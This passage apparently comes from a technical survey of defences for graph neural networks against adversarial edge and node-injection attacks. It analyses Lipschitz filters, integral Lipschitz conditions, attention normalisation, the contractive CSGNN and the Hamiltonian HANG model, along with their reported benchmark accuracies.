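Here x holds one feature value per node, and training adjusts the K coefficients h. If S is symmetric and x is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each multiplication by S multiplies x by λ. The whole filter therefore multiplies x by

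H(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + … + h_(K−1)λ^(K−1)

This polynomial is the filter's frequency response. In the three-paper graph, Â has the eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6. The eigenvector for 1 has the same sign at all three papers, while the eigenvector for −1/6 has the opposite sign at paper a to that at its neighbours. A GCN's response is H(λ) = λ, so it keeps the pattern that neighbours share and shrinks the pattern that separates a from its neighbours to a sixth of its size. The filter 1 − λ removes the shared pattern and slightly amplifies the one that separates a from its neighbours.

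For fixed edges, the filter's Lipschitz constant is the largest |H(λ)| over the graph's eigenvalues, because any feature change is a sum of perpendicular eigenvectors and the filter multiplies each one by its H(λ).

An edge attack replaces S by a matrix S′ with different eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the unit eigenvectors and eigenvalues of S, and wⱼ and μⱼ those of S′. Then

uᵢᵀ(S′ − S)wⱼ = (μⱼ − λᵢ) · uᵢᵀwⱼ

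uᵢᵀ(H(S′) − H(S))wⱼ = (H(μⱼ) − H(λᵢ)) · uᵢᵀwⱼ

If the slope of H never exceeds s in absolute value, H(μⱼ) and H(λᵢ) differ by at most s times the distance between μⱼ and λᵢ. Squaring both lines and adding over all pairs gives

‖H(S′) − H(S)‖_F ≤ s · ‖S′ − S‖_F

Limiting the slope thus limits the effect of edge changes. The limit has to hold over the whole range of possible eigenvalues, which is −1 to 1 for Â, because nobody knows the attacked graph in advance.

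The GCN's response has slope 1, and the filter ½ + ½λ has half that slope. In the one-layer example, two false edges lower the GCN's output from 0.698 to −0.150, but they lower this filter's output only from 0.849 to 0.425, so its prediction doesn't change. Both filters have a largest response of 1, so the improvement doesn't come from scaling down the output.

The flatter filter loses some of the benefit of message passing. Suppose that, without any attack, the target's own feature is misleadingly −1 while both neighbours have +1. The GCN's output is 0.032, which is still correct, but the flatter filter's is −0.484. A filter with a slope of zero does not use the edges at all. Limiting the slope therefore works much like GraphSAGE's separate weight for the node itself, and it helps only if a node's own features are informative.

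### Integral Lipschitz filters

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2020) proposed a related condition. They call a filter integral Lipschitz if |λH′(λ)| stays below some constant C, where H′ is the slope of H. The factor λ makes the condition suitable for relative changes, which alter edge weights by a percentage. If every weight grows by a small fraction ε, each eigenvalue moves from λ to (1 + ε)λ and the response changes by about ελH′(λ), whose magnitude is at most Cε.

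Edge weights change by a few percent when the links in a communication network become slightly stronger or weaker. An attacker who adds an edge raises its weight from 0 to 1, which is not a small percentage change.

The measure of distance is also a poor fit for attacks on particular nodes. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, by Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti, gives it as

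d(S, S′) = min over P of ‖SPᵀ − PᵀS′‖

where P runs over all ways of renumbering the nodes. Suppose an attacker gives paper a all the citations of paper b and gives b all those of a. The new graph is a renumbered copy of the old one, so the distance is zero, yet both predictions may change. A guarantee based on this distance can only say that the outputs agree after the same renumbering.

The condition also makes large eigenvalues hard to tell apart. Since the slope at λ is at most C/λ, the response can change by at most C · ln(λ₂/λ₁) between positive eigenvalues λ₁ < λ₂. That is 0.69C between 1 and 2, but only 0.095C between 10 and 11. If two classes differ mainly in patterns with large eigenvalues, an integral Lipschitz filter can hardly separate them. A ReLU between two filters can recover part of the difference, because it turns a single eigenvector into a mixture of several. In the three-paper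 graph, it turns (0, 1, −1) into (0, 1, 0), which is a combination of all three eigenvectors.

Arghal and colleagues state that stability to edge changes also yields a bound for feature changes, and vice versa. The first direction requires a separate limit on h₀, because the filter H(λ) = 1,000 has zero slope but multiplies every feature change by 1,000. The other direction holds, but with a looser limit. By Markov's inequality for polynomials, a polynomial of degree d that stays within ±c between −1 and 1 has a slope of at most d²c there. For a filter with five coefficients, a response limit of c therefore guarantees only a slope limit of 16c.

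### Enforcing the limit on sampled frequencies

Arghal and colleagues impose the response limit during training:

1. Choose m frequencies. For a fixed graph, these are its eigenvalues. For graphs that change over time, draw them at random from the range of eigenvalues in the training graphs.
2. Build a matrix V whose row for frequency λ is (1, λ, λ², …, λ^(K−1)), so that Vh lists the filter's responses.
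3. Take an ordinary gradient step on all the coefficients.
4. Project each filter's coefficients so that no listed response exceeds c, and return to step 3.

The same procedure can limit λH′(λ), which is also a polynomial in λ, with coefficients 0, h₁, 2h₂ and so on.

For random frequencies, the limit holds on all but a share ε of the range, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (4/ε) · (K ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ))

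With five coefficients, covering 95% of the range with 99% confidence takes about 2,600 samples, while a thousand samples cover about 89%. Because a Lipschitz constant is a maximum, an attacker could in principle exploit the remaining 11%. An evenly spaced grid would do better. If a five-coefficient filter obeys the limit c at 1,000 evenly spaced points on an interval of length 2, Markov's inequality guarantees that it never exceeds c by 2% or more between those points.

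The projection in the published algorithm does not quite match the constraint. It rotates the coefficients using the singular value decomposition of V and clips each rotated coefficient to c divided by the corresponding singular value. The mismatch arises because rotating the list of responses preserves its Euclidean length but not necessarily its largest entry. For example, with filters h₀ + h₁λ, the frequencies −1, 0 and 1, and c = 1, the rule permits 0.577 + 0.707λ, whose response at λ = 1 is 1.28, above the limit. It also cuts the constant filter H(λ) = 1, which satisfies the limit, down to 0.577. With 1,000 frequencies and a single coefficient, it would cut that filter to 0.032, so the limit it enforces can be much stricter than c.

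The limit also applies to each filter separately, but a layer sums the outputs of many filters. If a layer has 1,433 input features and 16 outputs, as in a GCN for Cora, and every filter has response c at the same frequency, the layer can amplify a change in its input by a factor of √(1,433 · 16) · c, or about 151c. A tight bound for the layer has to treat the filters together, as Juvina and colleagues do.

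Arghal and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks. In one, a GNN had to identify the node where a signal started, based on how the signal later spread through a fixed network. In the other, moving agents had to fly as a flock while communicating only with nearby agents, and the GNN learned to imitate a controller that has information about all of them. For the flocking task, the researchers drew 1,000 frequencies between −0.75 and 1.25.

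They added Gaussian noise or maximum-norm adversarial changes to the inputs and plotted the results without giving numerical accuracies or losses. As the noise grew, the unconstrained GNN deteriorated quickly and the constrained one much less. Against the adversary, the constrained GNN did as well as adversarial training on the first task and nearly as well on the flock, although it was trained without attacks. These results are encouraging for feature changes, but neither task classifies nodes and no attacker altered the edges, so the slope argument remains untested in those settings.

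### Normalised attention

A GAT can give nearly all of its attention to a false neighbour with a high enough score. The normalisation by Dasoulas and colleagues limits this by keeping the scores small. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, a false neighbour that is one of five vectors receives at most e²/(e² + 4), or 65%, of the attention, and one of 20 receives at most 28%.

Limiting the scores brings attention closer to a plain average, in which false neighbours can still outweigh true ones. The normalisation also divides by the length of the longest vector, so an attacker can push all the other scores towards zero by adding a neighbour with a very long vector. The model then no longer distinguishes between the true neighbours. Without tests against attacks, the normalisation's value as a defence is unknown.

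### A contractive system for features and edges

In *Resilient Graph Neural Networks*, Eliasof, Murari and colleagues (2023) let their model, CSGNN, change the adjacency matrix as well as the node vectors. They treat its layers as small time steps of a dynamical system. Such a system is contractive if any two solutions never move further apart, which means its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

Each layer updates the adjacency matrix by

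A ← A + h · σ(M(A))

where h is the step size, σ is a leaky ReLU (a ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them) and M is a linear map with nine learned coefficients. In the first layer, for two different nodes i and j with degrees rᵢ and rⱼ,

M(A)ᵢⱼ = k₁Aᵢⱼ + k₃(rᵢ + rⱼ)/(2n) + k₅ · (sum of all entries)/n²

Eliasof and colleagues prove that if k₁ is sufficiently negative and h is sufficiently small, the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the clean and attacked matrices never grows. This sum starts at twice the number of flipped edges.

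The theorem does not imply that the network finds the false edges. If all the coefficients except k₁ are zero, the update multiplies every edge weight by the same number. More generally, the update uses no features, so in the first layer it treats a false edge exactly like a true one whose endpoints have the same total degree. The network may learn to weaken edges between low-degree nodes, which attackers tend to choose.

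The node vectors change according to the differences between neighbours:

F ← F − h · G(A)ᵀ σ(G(A) F W) Wᵀ K

where G(A) computes Aᵢⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ) for every pair, and W and K are weight matrices, with K symmetric. On an undirected graph this is simpler than it looks. Each pair appears once in each direction, and for a leaky ReLU with slope a for negative inputs, σ(x) − σ(−x) = (1 + a)x. The nonlinearity therefore cancels, and the layer is a linear graph filter that keeps the node's own vector and subtracts a multiple of its differences from its neighbours. If K is the identity and h is small, the filter only shrinks these differences, so the step is contractive in the features.

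For the two updates together, if the features change by ε₁ and the adjacency matrix by ε₂, the final node vectors move by at most

ε₁ + ε₂ · Σ hᵢLᵢ

where Lᵢ is the sensitivity of layer i to edge changes. Like the general edge bound, Lᵢ depends on the features, so contraction does not remove the effect of false edges. Nor does the guarantee cover the main model in the experiments, which learns K freely and need not be contractive in the features.

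The table shows test accuracy in percent after Metattack changed 25% of the edges before training. Pro-GNN learns a cleaned adjacency matrix along with its weights, and Mid-GCN changes the GCN's frequency response to favour the middle frequencies. Polblogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes, without node features.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
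| GCN | 47.5 | 56.9 | 75.5 | 49.2 |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7 | 69.0 | 86.8 | 63.2 |
| Mid-GCN | 72.9 | 69.1 | – | – |
| CSGNN | 74.5 | 72.9 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| CSGNN, contractive in the features | 72.3 | 72.9 | – | – |
| CSGNN without the adjacency update | 70.3 | 70.2 | – | – |

CSGNN recovers much of the lost accuracy, but contraction does not seem to be the main reason. Enforcing contraction for the features made no difference on Citeseer and lowered accuracy by two points on Cora. Without the adjacency update, the model still beat the GCN on Cora by about 23 points, compared with 27 for the full model. Most of the benefit thus comes from a linear filter that retains the node's own vector. With 5% of Cora's edges changed, a more realistic budget, CSGNN scored 82.2%, no better than Pro-GNN (82.3%) or Mid-GCN (82.9%).

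Eliasof and colleagues cite earlier work on Lipschitz-regularised GNNs and note that it controls sensitivity only to the features, but they do not compare CSGNN with any such network. Their results therefore do not show whether the coupled system is better than a penalty on the weights.

CSGNN also did better than the other models tested on graphs from adaptive attacks, but other researchers had designed those attacks against different defences. An attack on CSGNN itself would need some care, because Aᵢⱼ enters the feature update squared. An edge of weight 0.1 has only 1% of the effect of a full edge, and the derivative at zero is zero. In the first layer, the gradient therefore doesn't show which edges to add, even if adding one would do great damage.

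CSGNN did badly when attackers added new nodes to the graph of a trained model. Under one such attack, TDGIA, its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 49.3% on one version of Cora and from 73.2% to 30.3% on one version of Citeseer. A Lipschitz bound applies to evasion attacks like this one, but most of the successes were against poisoning. The adjacency update also needs a number for every pair of nodes, about 29 billion for ogbn-arxiv.

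### Energy conservation

Contraction can also erase the differences between classes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a system in which a coordinate x shrinks as e^(−t) and a coordinate y shrinks as e^(−5t). Suppose y = 1 identifies the class and an attacker changes x by 0.01. At time 3, the signal in y has shrunk to 0.0000003, while the attacker's change is still 0.0005. A classifier that gives x even a thousandth of the weight of y can be wrong, because the margin has shrunk faster than the perturbation despite the system's small Lipschitz constant.

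Zhao and colleagues instead propose a network called HANG, based on Hamiltonian mechanics. Every node has a position vector q and a momentum vector p, both computed from its features. They evolve by

dq/dt = ∂E/∂p, dp/dt = −∂E/∂q

where the energy E is a function that the network learns using two GCN layers. The final positions go to the classifier. Along any solution, E changes at the rate

(∂E/∂q)(∂E/∂p) − (∂E/∂p)(∂E/∂q) = 0

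so the energy stays constant. A variant, HANG-quad, uses an energy with a quadratic momentum term. If the rest of the energy has a strict local minimum, solutions that start near the corresponding resting point stay near it.

Conserving energy does not by itself limit the Lipschitz constant. With E = (100p² + q²)/2, a change in the initial momentum p can move the position q by ten times as much, and a larger ratio between the two coefficients gives a larger factor. An edge attack also changes E, because E contains the propagation matrix. The clean and attacked networks each conserve their own energy, which does not limit the difference between their outputs.

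The network in the experiments also does not conserve energy exactly. Zhao and colleagues approximate the equations with three Euler steps of size 1, each of which follows the current direction in a straight line. For the simple energy (p² + q²)/2, each step doubles the energy, so the three steps increase it eightfold. By contrast, Eliasof and colleagues prove their contraction result for the discrete steps that their network takes.

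The results against edge attacks are mixed. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Polblogs, HANG-quad reached 86.9% accuracy, though with a standard deviation of 8.9 points across runs. Plain HANG reached 65.8%, below GRAND, a network based on heat diffusion, at 67.7%. On PubMed, the two Hamiltonian models, HANG and HANG-quad, scored about 85%, compared with 75.5% for the GCN, but GraphCON, a network of coupled oscillators, scored 86.0%. Energy conservation alone therefore does not explain the robustness to false edges.

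The models did much better than the GCN when attackers injected new nodes into the test graph. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora when the attackers used projected gradient descent to choose the new nodes' features.

| Model | No attack | Up to 60 nodes, black-box | Up to 60 nodes, white-box | Up to 200 nodes, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 31.2 |
| HANG | 87.1 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 66.0 |
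| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 29.6 |

HANG's advantage of more than 30 points under the white-box attack is the strongest result, since that attack used the model's own gradients. HANG-quad seems almost unaffected by 60 nodes, but its accuracy collapses at 200. Its white-box results may also overstate its robustness. On Citeseer, it scored 72.2% under the white-box attack and 71.1% under the black-box one. The difference is within the variation between runs, but a white-box attacker could reuse the black-box attack, and knowing the model should have helped. The gradients may have guided the attack poorly, perhaps because HANG-quad's energy contains a sine function. An attack that does not rely on gradients could do more damage.
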